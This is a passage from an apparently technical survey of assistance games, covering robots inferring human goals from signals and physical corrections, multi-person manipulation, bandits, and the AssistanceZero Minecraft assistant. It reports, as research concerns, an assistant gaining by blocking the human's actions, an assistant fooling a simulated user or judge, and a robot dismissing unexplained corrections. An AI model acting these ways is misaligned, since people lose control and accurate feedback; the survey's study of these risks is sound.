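A human who wants the tall shape now prefers to put the block on top, because this makes the literal robot certain of the goal, while a block at the side leaves it assigning a one-third probability to the low shape. A human who wants the low shape still prefers the side. The pragmatic robot can work out that each goal now has its own move, so when it sees a block go to the side, it becomes certain of the low shape, even if b was tiny. It then puts its own block at the side, which means the human can now get either shape.

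Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the teaching human and the pragmatic robot are an optimal pair under demanding conditions, one of which is that every goal has its own signals. If the teaching human's best move is the same for two goals, the robot learns only that the goal is one of the two. They leave that case to future work.

The signals must also let the pair get as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. This holds in the blocks example, since starting the tall shape on top doesn't reduce the reward. It fails in the paperclip example, where a human with θ = 0.49 gave up 0.02 in reward to send a better message. The pair might still do well there, but the proof doesn't apply, because it works by showing that the pair gets as much reward as a fully informed team could.

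The last condition, that both players are rational in the limit, is the hardest to believe of real people. With the same b, if the human's own rationality parameter is 1, a block at the side raises the pragmatic robot's belief in the low shape only to 0.31, and the robot builds the tall one. If the parameter is 5, the belief reaches 0.71. The signal also depends on the imagined literal robot making mistakes. If it never did, either move would earn the human 0 if they wanted the low shape and 2 if they wanted the tall one, so they would have no reason to prefer the informative move. As the imagined robot becomes more reliable, the human's preference shrinks exponentially, and the human has to be more precise to act on it. People may well arrive at "side means low" by intuition, but they seem unlikely to reach it by this calculation.

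### When people do not teach

A pragmatic robot assumes that a person is teaching it, so it can draw the wrong conclusion when the person isn't. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that watches someone walk along a pavement and has to infer whether it may walk on the grass. Someone who just wants to reach their destination might take the pavement even if the grass is allowed, whereas someone teaching the robot would have walked on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the robot starts at 50–50 and non-teachers choose evenly between two permitted routes, a literal robot, which assumes the person isn't teaching, ends up two-thirds sure that the grass is forbidden, while a pragmatic robot ends up certain of it.

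Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is worse than the opposite one, reading a teacher literally. Write U for the reward the pair shares. Then

U(teaching human, pragmatic robot) ≥ U(teaching human, literal robot) ≥ U(solo human, literal robot) ≥ U(solo human, pragmatic robot)

Each step follows from a definition. The pragmatic robot is the best response to the teaching human, so replacing it with the literal robot can't improve the result. The teaching human does at least as well with the literal robot as the solo human does. The literal robot is the best response to the solo human. The proof requires only that teaching doesn't make the result worse with a literal robot, not that people teach optimally.

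The block game follows this ranking. If one human in five wants the low shape, and each robot always makes the move it thinks best, the average rewards are:

| | Solo human | Teaching human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic robot | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The pragmatic robot loses points with solo humans who want the tall shape and happen to start at the side, because it mistakes their starting point for a deliberate message.

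Real people did not follow the ranking exactly. Milli and Dragan reused data that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 online participants, who steered through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or took away 2 points, which makes eight possible reward functions. All participants earned money for their own points, but some also learned that another person would watch their route and then play on a different grid. They would earn that person's points as well. These participants visited more of the safe colours and sometimes looped over them.

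The researchers then measured how often each robot guessed the right reward function. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. With people who were teaching, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one, but the difference was not significant. The pragmatic robot did no better even though it used a leading cognitive model of teaching, with parameters chosen to fit these participants.

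Part of the explanation is that the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the participants who were supposed to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mix, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains a drop of only about ten percentage points, which would still leave the pragmatic robot ahead, so people must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

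Milli and Dragan prove that a model that predicts people better can be worse at inferring their goals. In their experiment, a mixture of the two kinds of human fitted the data far better, but the robot's guesses did not improve. In the counterexample they use for the proof, goal B is twice as common as goal A, but the robot assumes they are equally common. People with either goal are equally likely to take a certain action, so a robot with an accurate model of their behavior assigns A and B equal probability after observing it. A model that wrongly treats the action as more typical of B leads to a better guess, because this error offsets the false assumption about how common the goals are.

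Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control over the outcome, whether or not its model of them is accurate. The block game supports this. A person who wants the low shape can't get it by any move if the robot is literal. If the robot is pragmatic, someone who wants the tall shape and carelessly starts at the side gets the wrong one, but could have got the right one by starting on top. The reply is convincing about correctability, but it is a weaker answer to Milli and Dragan, whose theorem is about the shared reward and whose data measure how often the robot guesses the reward function correctly. It also assumes that people learn how the robot interprets each move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only on simulated humans, so nobody yet knows how quickly real people would learn this.

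In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) avoid layers of reasoning about reasoning by assuming that the human makes one plan for both players and expects the assistant to do its part. The assistant looks for goals whose joint plans fit what the human has done and said. For example, if a person puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", the assistant has to use the number of plates to work out how many to bring.

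This approach can go wrong because both players act. If the assistant treats its own behaviour as part of the human's plan, it will take having stood still so far as evidence that the human wants something the assistant can't help with, which gives it a reason to keep standing still. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this by updating the assistant's belief about what the human wants on the human's actions alone.

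### Pushing a robot arm

People who work next to a robot often correct it with their hands. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a desk higher than its owner wants, and the owner pushes it down. Most robots built for close contact use *impedance control*, which makes the arm behave as if a spring tied it to its planned path. The arm gives way to the push but returns to the path when the owner lets go, so the owner has to keep pushing all the way across the desk.

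Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treat the push as evidence about θ instead. Their paper brings together and extends work that Bajcsy and others published in 2017 and 2018. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the path, such as its height above the table, minus a penalty for the effort the human has to make. θ is the list of weights. When the robot feels a push, it

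1. bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, to estimate the path the human would have preferred
2. compares the features of the two paths and changes its weights accordingly
3. plans a new path with the new weights and carries on.

If ξ_AI is the robot's path, ξ_H is the bent path and Φ(ξ) is how much of each feature a path has, the update is

new θ = old θ + α · (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_AI))

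where α sets how fast the robot learns. Say the planned path scores 0.8 for height, the push brings this down to 0.5, and α is 1. The weight on height drops by 0.3, and the robot carries the cup lower for the rest of the way. Because it has changed its weights and not just its path, the correction also applies to places the owner never touched. A robot that someone pushes away from one obstacle will keep further from the next one too.

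The method simplifies an assistance game in several ways so that it runs fast enough to use while someone is pushing the robot. The robot keeps a single best guess of θ instead of a belief over its possible values. It also plans as if it will soon learn θ and nobody will touch the robot again. It therefore never asks a question or waits for a correction, and it loses the benefits of planning around a person who will answer later. But it also can't plan to leave work for the person. Losey and colleagues want this restriction because a robot should not rely on people to move it.

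The researchers compared the method with plain impedance control in a study with ten people and a seven-jointed arm. The arm carried a cup at a spilling angle, too high above a table, or over a laptop, and the participants had to correct it. With the learning robot, they pushed less hard and for less time, and the cup's path was closer to the desired one. On a seven-point scale, they rated the robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for impedance control. They didn't find it any more predictable. One said that after a hard push it would sometimes "fall into another mode, and then do things correctly". The researchers had chosen the goals and shown each participant the desired path, so the study measures how well people can convey a goal they have just seen, and is weaker evidence of how well they can convey their own preferences.

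A push rarely changes only what the person means to change. If the owner tilts the cup a little while pushing it down, the update also makes the robot slightly favor tilted cups. Losey and colleagues therefore tried a second rule, which updates only the feature that changed most. In a simulation with a clumsy human, this cut the number of time steps with corrections from 5.24 to 3.56. In a study with twelve people, it led to fewer updates in the wrong direction. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, the robot also ended up with better weights. When only the height was wrong, the results were better for the angle but worse for the height.

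Both rules treat each push as separate evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues that people's corrections are often connected, and has the robot interpret them together.

### Corrections about something the robot does not represent

Now suppose the robot's list of features contains the height of the cup but not its angle. The owner twists the cup upright and accidentally lifts it slightly. The robot can interpret this only as a preference for more height, so it starts carrying the cup higher. The owner pushes it down, and the robot revises its estimate again. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) shows a real robot arm swinging up and down in this way.

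A probability distribution over θ doesn't help, because it can only spread belief among goals that the robot can represent. Bobu and colleagues have the robot also estimate whether *any* of these goals explains the push. It calculates the smallest push, u*, that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and compares this with the actual push, u:

β̂ = k / (2λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of directions in which the human can push and λ is the weight on effort. If the owner pushes straight down to lower the cup, u is close to u*, so β̂ is large. Twisting the cup takes a lot of effort for a small change in height, so β̂ is small, and the push was probably about something else. The robot turns β̂ into a probability p that its features explain the push, based on earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. In simplified form, the update becomes

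new θ = old θ + α · p · (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_AI))

The new rule is the same as the earlier one when p = 1, and the robot learns nothing when p = 0. In a study with twelve people, the new rule gave significantly lower regret when participants corrected something outside the robot's list of features. There was no significant difference when they corrected something on the list.

So the robot avoids learning the wrong lesson but still doesn't learn what the person meant. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot which can't explain a correction might stop and ask or, when working close to a person, might dismiss the correction and carry on. Dismissing it seems a poor choice for alignment, since the corrections a designer didn't foresee are the ones that matter most. The springiness of the arm protects the owner here, because they can still hold the cup upright for as long as they are willing to, even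 if the robot learns nothing from it.

The test can also miss the problem. Bobu and colleagues asked people to guide the arm so that the cup stayed away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for that distance. Some of the paths also avoided a laptop, and the robot became confident that this was what people wanted. Such mistakes become more likely as the robot's list of features grows, because a richer set of goals can explain almost any single push. Only many varied corrections would reveal that a feature is missing. A low β̂ also doesn't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people push.

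When a robot detects that it may be missing a feature, it can ask a person to teach it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the person guides the robot's arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is absent, for example from right above a laptop to well clear of it. The robot learns the feature from these movements and adds it to its list. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends this method to teaching a robot each feature before teaching it how they combine.

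Teaching the AI a missing feature takes some work from the person. In a comparison in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), the feature-teaching method needed ten extra demonstrations for each missing feature. The paper's own method, which doesn't rely on a list of features, did better when any were missing, though the teacher was a simulated human.

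*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for another kind of gap, where the robot knows about a feature but people have neglected to show it. If someone cares about a feature, it should vary little between their demonstrations. The robot looks for features that vary a lot, says in words which ones it is unsure about, and asks for demonstrations of those. This recovered the reward significantly better than asking at random. A feature might also vary a lot because the person doesn't care about it, but asking is a reasonable way to find out.

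### Several people and one robot

So far the person has had no reason to mislead the robot, because both want the same thing, but this changes when the robot works for several people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that tries to maximise some combination of everyone's rewards, such as the sum, while each person cares only about their own. If two people share the desk and one wants it slightly tidier than the other, that person can pretend to want it spotless so that the robot's compromise is closer to what they actually want.

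When demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does later, a theorem about voting that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 applies. If a deterministic rule gives everybody a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do, then either one person decides everything or the robot can choose between only two outcomes. Fickinger and colleagues also found manipulation in a simulation with two people and a standard form of IRL. The second person did best by demonstrating honestly when the two had similar preferences, but did better with a misleading demonstration when their preferences conflicted.

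Acting has an advantage over voting here, in that it has consequences. In another version of the game, people take turns choosing among several options and receive the reward for whatever they choose. The robot watches and then makes one choice for everybody. To mislead the robot, a person has to keep choosing things they like less. Suppose each person chooses T times, someone's favourite option is worth R to them, and their next best is worth Δ less. Being untruthful in more than a fraction 1 − γ of their choices costs them more than T(1 − γ)Δ, and the most they could gain from the robot's choice is R. So it can't pay if

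T > R / ((1 − γ) · Δ)

With R = 0.6 and Δ = 0.2, thirty-one choices are enough to rule out lying in more than a tenth of them. If the robot counts each person's most frequent choice as their vote, a person has to lie about half the time to change their vote, and seven choices are enough to make honesty everyone's best strategy.

The protection weakens as the robot's later actions become more important. These results assume that the robot acts once, at the end. If it acted a thousand times, a successful lie could benefit the liar up to a thousand times as much, and people would have to demonstrate for correspondingly longer. Even when each person demonstrates once and the robot acts once, the improvement over ordinary voting is modest. With three people and three options, Fickinger and colleagues calculate that demonstrating removes the opportunity to manipulate in one ninth of all cases.

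Even when people act honestly, the robot may not learn enough about their preferences. Suppose Ana values options A, B and C at 0.55, 0 and 0.45, and Ben values them at 0, 0.55 and 0.45. Option C is worth 0.9 to them together, against 0.55 for A or B. But Ana always chooses A and Ben always chooses B, so the robot never sees anyone choose C. A robot serving one person can serve them perfectly once it has seen them choose their favourite, but Fickinger and colleagues prove that with several people, the regret of a robot that watches and then commits can grow in proportion to the length of the game. They propose a robot that carries out a person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before. Ana then has to choose C once she has had A, and the robot learns the order of her preferences.

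## Computing and learning to assist

Most of the results so far describe what ideal policies would achieve, but finding those policies is a separate problem. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac need only four steps of reasoning because their games meet special conditions. Without such conditions, finding ideal policies can be very hard, even when the person has fixed habits and never reacts to the assistant's plans.

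### A person with fixed habits

In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014), Fern, Natarajan and colleagues study what they call a hidden-goal Markov decision process. A person picks a goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, then takes turns with an assistant that can see everything except the goal. The person follows a fixed, possibly poor policy, and the assistant can always choose to do nothing.

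Finding the assistant's best policy in this model is *PSPACE-complete*, even if the outcome of every action is certain. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. When outcomes are certain, solving a general POMDP is only NP-complete, which is probably easier. The same restriction doesn't help here because the person's choices can still be random.

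The proof uses a game built on a logical formula made of many clauses. The person's hidden goal is one clause picked at random. The person and the assistant take turns setting variables to true or false, with the person choosing each value by coin flip, and the assistant earns 1 point if the hidden clause is true at the end. To be sure of the point, the assistant needs a strategy that makes every clause true however the coins fall, and deciding whether one exists is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

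In this game the person's moves reveal nothing about their goal. Real people's moves usually reveal a lot, so Fern and colleagues also study an easier model, in which the assistant offers one *helper action* before each of the person's moves. If it matches a move that the person considers good, they accept it and the pair earns 1 point. If not, they ignore it without penalty. The assistant can do well by simply offering the action that the person is most likely to accept each time. Its expected regret, compared with an assistant that knows the goal, is at most the *entropy* of the goal distribution, which measures how uncertain the goal is at the start.

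To see why, suppose someone is clicking through to one of 1,024 equally likely folders, and the folder determines every click. The assistant offers the likeliest next click. If it is wrong, the click the person made instead had a probability of at most one half, so the assistant can rule out at least half of the folders that were still possible. 1,024 folders can be halved only ten times, so the assistant makes at most ten wrong offers, however long the path is. This matches the entropy, which is 10 bits. If the person wants one particular folder half the time, the entropy falls to about 6 bits. Fern and colleagues also give a version of the policy that doesn't need to know how common each goal is, and its regret grows only logarithmically with the number of goals.

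The helper-action model assumes that the pair does no worse than the human alone. In the model, the person is competent without help, recognises good offers, and loses nothing by refusing bad ones. The model nearly fits an assistant that offers to file notes, but not one that files them without asking. Fern and colleagues tested more general versions of their method with people playing two simple computer games and in a tool that suggests folder shortcuts. The assistants substantially reduced the work in all three.

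### A person who reacts to the plan

A person who knows how the assistant will respond may choose a different action as a result. The coordinator from the original assistance game can account for this, but it has to consider every table that assigns a human action to each possible goal θ. Malik and colleagues noticed that nearly all of these tables can be ignored, because the human knows θ and will pick the best action for it.

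In one example, a human and a robot share a kitchen, and at each step each of them prepares one ingredient or nothing. A sandwich needs two portions of bread and one of meat. Tomato soup needs one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. Suppose the robot plans to prepare meat now and then copy whatever the human has just made. A human who wants soup should start with tomatoes, since the robot will then add the second portion while the human adds the bread, and one who wants a sandwich should start with bread. The planner can compute both first moves directly, without checking all 16 ways of assigning a first move to each recipe.

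It can do so because it plans backwards from the end of the game, so it already knows how the robot will follow up each human action. Write σ for a robot plan, which consists of an action a_AI for now and a follow-up plan v(a_H) for each human action. Let s include both the state of the world and θ. The value of the plan in s is then

V_σ(s) = R(s) + γ · max over a_H of Σ T(s' | s, a_H, a_AI) · V_v(a_H)(s')

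where R(s) is the reward in s and the sum runs over the next states s'. The "max" is the human's choice, made separately for each θ. Malik and colleagues prove that this *generalised Bellman update* still finds an optimal pair of policies, and that it cuts the time and memory for each planning step by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ|. With four actions each and ten goals, the planner considers 4 options per step where the coordinator faced over four million. In their tests, exact solvers ran several orders of magnitude faster.

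The update also allows for human error. Instead of taking the maximum over the human's actions, the planner can average over them, weighting each action by how likely the human is to choose it given its value. This covers Boltzmann-rational people, for example. The robot's policy is then optimal for a person who makes mistakes in the way the model predicts. In the larger games that the update made solvable, the human taught the robot much as in the paperclip example, and the robot learned faster as a result.

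### A person who does not yet know what they like

Both models assume that the person knows θ. But someone setting up a new desk may have to try several layouts before they know which one suits them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps a person who is still learning what they prefer.

In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, someone repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. Each arm gives a random reward with an unknown average. In the assistive version, the person asks for an arm, and the robot pulls that arm or a different one. The person then sees the reward, while the robot sees only the requests. Regret is measured against a strategy of always pulling the best arm.

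The robot can guarantee that the person does no worse than they would alone by carrying out every request. Helping someone who already knows the best arm but sometimes requests another by mistake is also easy. If the robot always pulls the arm they have requested most often, its total expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. The regret of a person learning alone must keep growing, even if only logarithmically.

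The same robot can keep someone who is still learning stuck with a worse option. Suppose the owner of the desk knows that the old layout is fairly good and tries a new one that is better on average. The first few days go badly, so they ask for the old layout again. Once the old layout has the most requests, the robot sets it up every day, and neither of them learns that the new one is better. Chan and colleagues prove that this happens with positive probability. They also prove that a robot can avoid it by trying every option occasionally, but less often over time, and otherwise following the most frequent request. The average regret per round then goes to zero, as long as the person most often asks for whatever has worked best so far.

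A person who is better at learning alone isn't necessarily easier to help. Someone who uses the code described earlier, staying after a reward and switching after a failure, does badly alone. With help from a robot that had learned to read the code, they had a regret of 3.5 in a simulation with four arms and 50 rounds, against 3.2 for the best unassisted strategy. In general, if there are N arms and the robot is to pull a wrong one with probability at most f, the requests must carry at least

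(1 − f) · log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which arm is best. With 16 arms and an error rate of 10%, that is 2.6 bits.

The same simulations show what happens when the robot has the wrong idea of how the person learns. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no help:

| How the person chooses | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes they already know the best arm |
|---|---|---|
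| Best arm so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stay after a reward, switch after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| In proportion to each arm's chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal learning | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The wrong model made four of the five worse off than they were alone. Even the right model slightly hurt the near-optimal learner, because the training method found only an approximately optimal robot policy. A robot that copied every request would have avoided the loss. More encouragingly, a robot trained for the first strategy in the table also helped people who used any of the next three. Simple programs simulated all these people, and Chan and colleagues call for research on how real people learn.

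In another version, the robot either acts first or steps aside and lets the person pull an arm. The person has less reason to choose an arm only to convey information, because their choice now takes effect. The robot learned to try all the arms first so that the person can see what each is like, then step aside and watch which one the person chooses, and then pull that arm itself for the rest of the game. This earns a high reward, but it leaves the person with nothing to decide in the final rounds.

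### When both players learn

In the bandit, the robot's designer still has to know how the person learns. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study what a human and an assistant can achieve when they start without a shared code and learn one as they play. Their game has T rounds, each with one human action, one reply from the assistant, and a reward between 0 and 1. The sequence of preferences θ_t is fixed in advance.

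Unlike the AI in the original assistance game, this assistant sees the reward at the end of each round. It doesn't see θ_t, so it can't tell what reward a different reply would have received. In practice, something like a rating would have to stand in for the reward, and any errors in the ratings would affect what the assistant learns.

The benchmark is again the best pair of policies in hindsight, but with its total reward multiplied by a factor α. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give fast algorithms for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. Over many rounds, the average reward approaches or exceeds about 63% of the best pair's average.

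An assistant's policy is a list with one reply for each human action. If the human knows the list, they will choose whichever action leads to the best result for their current θ. Finding a good pair of policies therefore only requires finding a good list.

Suppose the owner of the desk can only leave a lamp on or off, and has six equally common wishes. The assistant can do one of three chores. Chore A satisfies wishes 1, 2, 3 and 4, chore B satisfies 1, 2 and 5, and chore C satisfies 3, 4 and 6. Adding B to an empty list of chores satisfies three wishes, but adding it to a list that already contains A satisfies only one more, wish 5. Functions with diminishing returns of this kind are called *submodular*, and mathematicians have good approximate methods for maximising them. The assistance game adds the constraint that each human action gets exactly one reply.

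Approximate methods can miss the best list. For example, picking the best chore first and then the best addition gives A and B, which satisfy five wishes, while B and C satisfy all six. Checking every list is easy with three chores and two signals, but the number of lists grows exponentially with the number of signals. The paper's algorithm avoids checking them all by working with mixtures, such as 70% of one reply and 30% of another. It improves the mixture a little after each round and then converts it to a definite list. The conversion keeps, on average, at least 1 − 1/e of the mixture's value.

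Almost certainly, no fast algorithm can do better. The lamp example is a small case of the *maximum coverage problem*, in which one chooses k sets from a collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the best coverage. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues turn any coverage problem into an assistance game where the elements are wishes, the sets are chores, and the human has k signals that have no other effect. A fast learning algorithm with a better factor would therefore also beat Feige's bound on the coverage problem. This would imply RP = NP, meaning that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which few computer scientists believe.

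In the hard cases, the owner has fewer signals than wishes. If the owner could name one of the six wishes, the assistant would have nothing difficult to work out. The 63% is also a worst-case guarantee, so many games will allow much more. But a pair can meet the guarantee and still do worse than the owner alone. In the earlier example, where the best pair scores 10 and the owner alone scores 9, a pair that scores only 6.3 would meet it.

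**A human who rarely changes plans and an assistant who learns quickly.** The human's algorithm computes a plan for both players and carries out the human's half. The assistant doesn't know the plan, so it has to learn its own half from the rewards and catch up each time the plan changes. The total regret is therefore at most the regret of the joint plan, plus the regret incurred while the assistant catches up, plus a small term for the chance of unusually many changes.

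This calls for a human who rarely changes policy and an assistant that adapts quickly. The paper's human algorithm changes its policy only about √T times, up to logarithmic factors. The assistant runs a separate learner for each human action, and each learner is designed to recover when the best reply changes. The assistant needs to know only its available actions and the reward it received, while the human has to know the game and plan for both players. That seems a strange division of work between a person and a machine. The proof also covers a pair of algorithms, and real people may change their habits more often than it allows.

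With this arrangement, regret grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks as T^(−1/4). Making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds. If the players can agree on a code before the game, regret grows only as T^(1/2), and the same improvement takes 100 times as many rounds. They draw a random string of human actions to use as a call sign. When the human changes plan, the human plays the call sign and then spells out the assistant's new policy in further actions. With four actions each and 10,000 rounds, the call sign takes 14 rounds and the policy takes 4. During those rounds the human's actions serve only as messages, but the assistant no longer has to find the new policy by trial and error.

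No algorithm can improve on T^(1/2) by more than logarithmic factors, and it is not known whether the players can reach that rate without an agreed code. The bounds also depend on the number of actions. With ten actions each, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the T^(3/4) bound exceeds the total available reward until about 100 million rounds have passed. With a code, the threshold is about 40,000 rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that the dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary.

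All of this fails if the preferences can depend on earlier play. Suppose there are three possible preferences but only two human actions, and the pair earns 1 point when the assistant guesses the preference. Because the two players choose their policies separately, there is always some preference that they will communicate correctly with probability at most one half, whatever they have learned. An adversary who has watched them play can pick such a preference every round. In hindsight, a code that gives up on the rarest preference would have been right in at least two-thirds of the rounds. The pair therefore loses at least one-sixth of a point per round compared with that code, however long they play.

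With three preferences, the pair can still reach 63% of the benchmark, but with five preferences and four actions, the adversary can keep it below 63%. This is a worst case, since people's tastes don't change in order to make assistance fail. But it means nobody can extend the guarantee to preferences shaped by the assistance without assuming something about how those preferences change.

### AssistanceZero

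These proofs apply to games with a short list of possible preferences. Laidlaw and colleagues study a much larger game and rely on measurement instead of proof. In their Minecraft task, a human and an assistant build a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 places, each holding air or one of nine kinds of block. Only the human can see the plan of the house. The pair gains 1 point for each action that brings the grid closer to the plan and loses 1 for each that takes it further away. There are over 10^400 possible plans and more than 20,000 possible actions, although most of the actions are unavailable at any given moment.

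The researchers first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward. The resulting assistant built 0% of the house when paired with a simulated builder. Its reward depended partly on what the builder did, and even a sensible guess about the plan was often wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing blocks lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

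Laidlaw and colleagues tried to give the assistant a clearer signal by rewarding it only for its own actions. With an extra incentive to place correct blocks, it then built about 7% of the house. They warn that this is no longer an assistance game and "could be dangerous", because the assistant may gain by preventing the human from acting. The shared reward values a correct block the same whoever places it, but when only the assistant's own blocks count, it can't earn the point for any block that the human places first.

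Their solution, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It builds on AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules and can tell who has won. An assistant knows neither what the human will do next nor what the house should look like, so AssistanceZero's network has four outputs, or *heads*:

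- a policy head, which suggests actions for the assistant
- a value head, which estimates the total reward still to come
- a goal head, which gives the probability of each type of block at each place in the finished house
- a human-action head, which predicts what the human will do next.

The goal head makes 10^400 plans manageable because the network never has to list them. To look ahead, the program picks an action for the assistant, draws a likely human action from its predictions, and works out the resulting state. It then estimates the reward using the goal probabilities, updated for what the imagined human action would reveal about the goal. The search therefore accounts for what the assistant will learn from the human later.

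With the same simulated builder, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house. The builder made 158 block placements and removals and the pair finished 80% of the house, compared with 200 and 71% when the builder worked alone. The trained network helped just as well without search, so search seems to matter mainly for training.

**Choosing a model of the human.** AssistanceZero computes a best response to a fixed human policy, so the policy has to resemble real people. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions with five people, half of them alone and half with an experienced player as assistant. They compared eight human models on how well they predicted these people's actions and how fast they built. Four of them show the pattern. Lower prediction error is better, and the last column should be close to the figure for real people:

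| Human model | Prediction error, people building alone | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, roughly Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero, near-optimal | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation plus search (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The models based on reward alone build too fast and predict people badly. Imitation predicts individual actions best, but its small errors add up, so it falls behind. The piKL method searches for rewarding actions while staying close to what the imitation model would do, and it comes close to people on both measures. The researchers also trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all the other models. The assistants trained with piKL models were the best, and those trained with the two reward-based models were the worst. This result fits poorly with the theory of assistance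 games, much of which assumes that people are rational or Boltzmann-rational.

The final comparison uses the piKL builder, which is more capable than the earlier one. The main alternative is an assistant that first learned to predict the builder's actions without seeing the plan, and was then fine-tuned on the experienced player's recorded help. These two steps imitate the early stages of training a chatbot.

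| Assistant | Human actions | House finished | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 90.0% | – |
| Fine-tuned | 241 | 90.4% | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 92.6% | 26.0% |

In a study with 16 people, each participant built the same house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an expert human. Participants didn't know which assistant they had. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that AssistanceZero would remove a whole group of wrong blocks after they had broken one or two.

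This is good evidence that assistance games can work at a much larger scale than before, but weaker evidence that they beat other ways of training an assistant. The fine-tuned assistant learned from only about nine sessions of expert help. The study includes no assistant trained with full RLHF because, Laidlaw and colleagues explain, raters would struggle to judge single moves, such as a step to the left. Anyone can also remove a misplaced block with one action, so an assistant that does well on average in this task may still be a poor choice for a job where the human can't undo its mistakes.

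Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how to train language models this way. The actions would be chat messages, and θ would be a written task description that only the human side can see. One language model would play the human, and another would judge at the end whether the task was done. An assistant that fooled the simulated human would still score badly with the judge, so it would have less reason to deceive and more reason to ask questions. For programming, the judge could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the human, which would reward the assistant for finding bugs that the human had missed. The plan moves the problem of approval from the user to the judge, since an assistant could still gain by fooling the judge. It also needs a language model that behaves like a real user, including when the user has to step in after the assistant makes a mistake.

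## Sharing control of one machine

In Minecraft, the builder and the assistant each place their own blocks, so the builder can keep working when the assistant makes a mistake. This is harder when a person and an assistant control the same robot arm, because a bad command from the assistant moves the gripper that the person needs to fix the mistake. The guarantees a designer can give depend on the rule that combines the two commands into one movement.

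### Three ways to combine commands

In *blending*, the weighted average of the two commands, the designer can fix the AI's weight α, at one half for example, or let it rise with the AI's confidence that it knows the goal. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, tested their own method against a blending system that measures confidence by distance:

confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D)

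Here d is the distance from the gripper to the nearest target, and the AI doesn't help beyond a distance of D. If D is 40 cm, the confidence is 0.25 at 30 cm and 0.75 at 10 cm.

*SAPS*, the system for steering pretrained robot models, includes a version in which α depends on how well the two commands agree. If φ is the angle between them,

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos φ))

The AI's command gets nearly all the weight when it points the same way as the person's, and almost none when the two are opposed. When they are at right angles, each gets half the weight, so the machine can hit a coffee cup even if either command alone would have steered it safely around.

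*Correction* changes the human's command only as much as some requirement demands. Some surgical robots, for example, project the surgeon's movement onto a permitted path such as a straight line. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes an early version that doesn't need a model of the machine, a list of goals or a model of the user. The program learns from experience how valuable each action is, given the situation and what the user is doing. It discards the actions whose value is too low and executes whichever of the rest is closest to the user's command. Staying close matters because people steer by watching what their commands do, and they steer worse when the machine doesn't follow those commands. Twelve people tried this proof of concept in a video game, and four tried it on a real quadrotor.

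*Switching* gives one party full control at a time. The trigger can be a button press or the AI's confidence passing a threshold. In the takeover version of *SAPS*, any movement of the joystick gives the person full control of the arm's motion, and letting go returns control to the AI.

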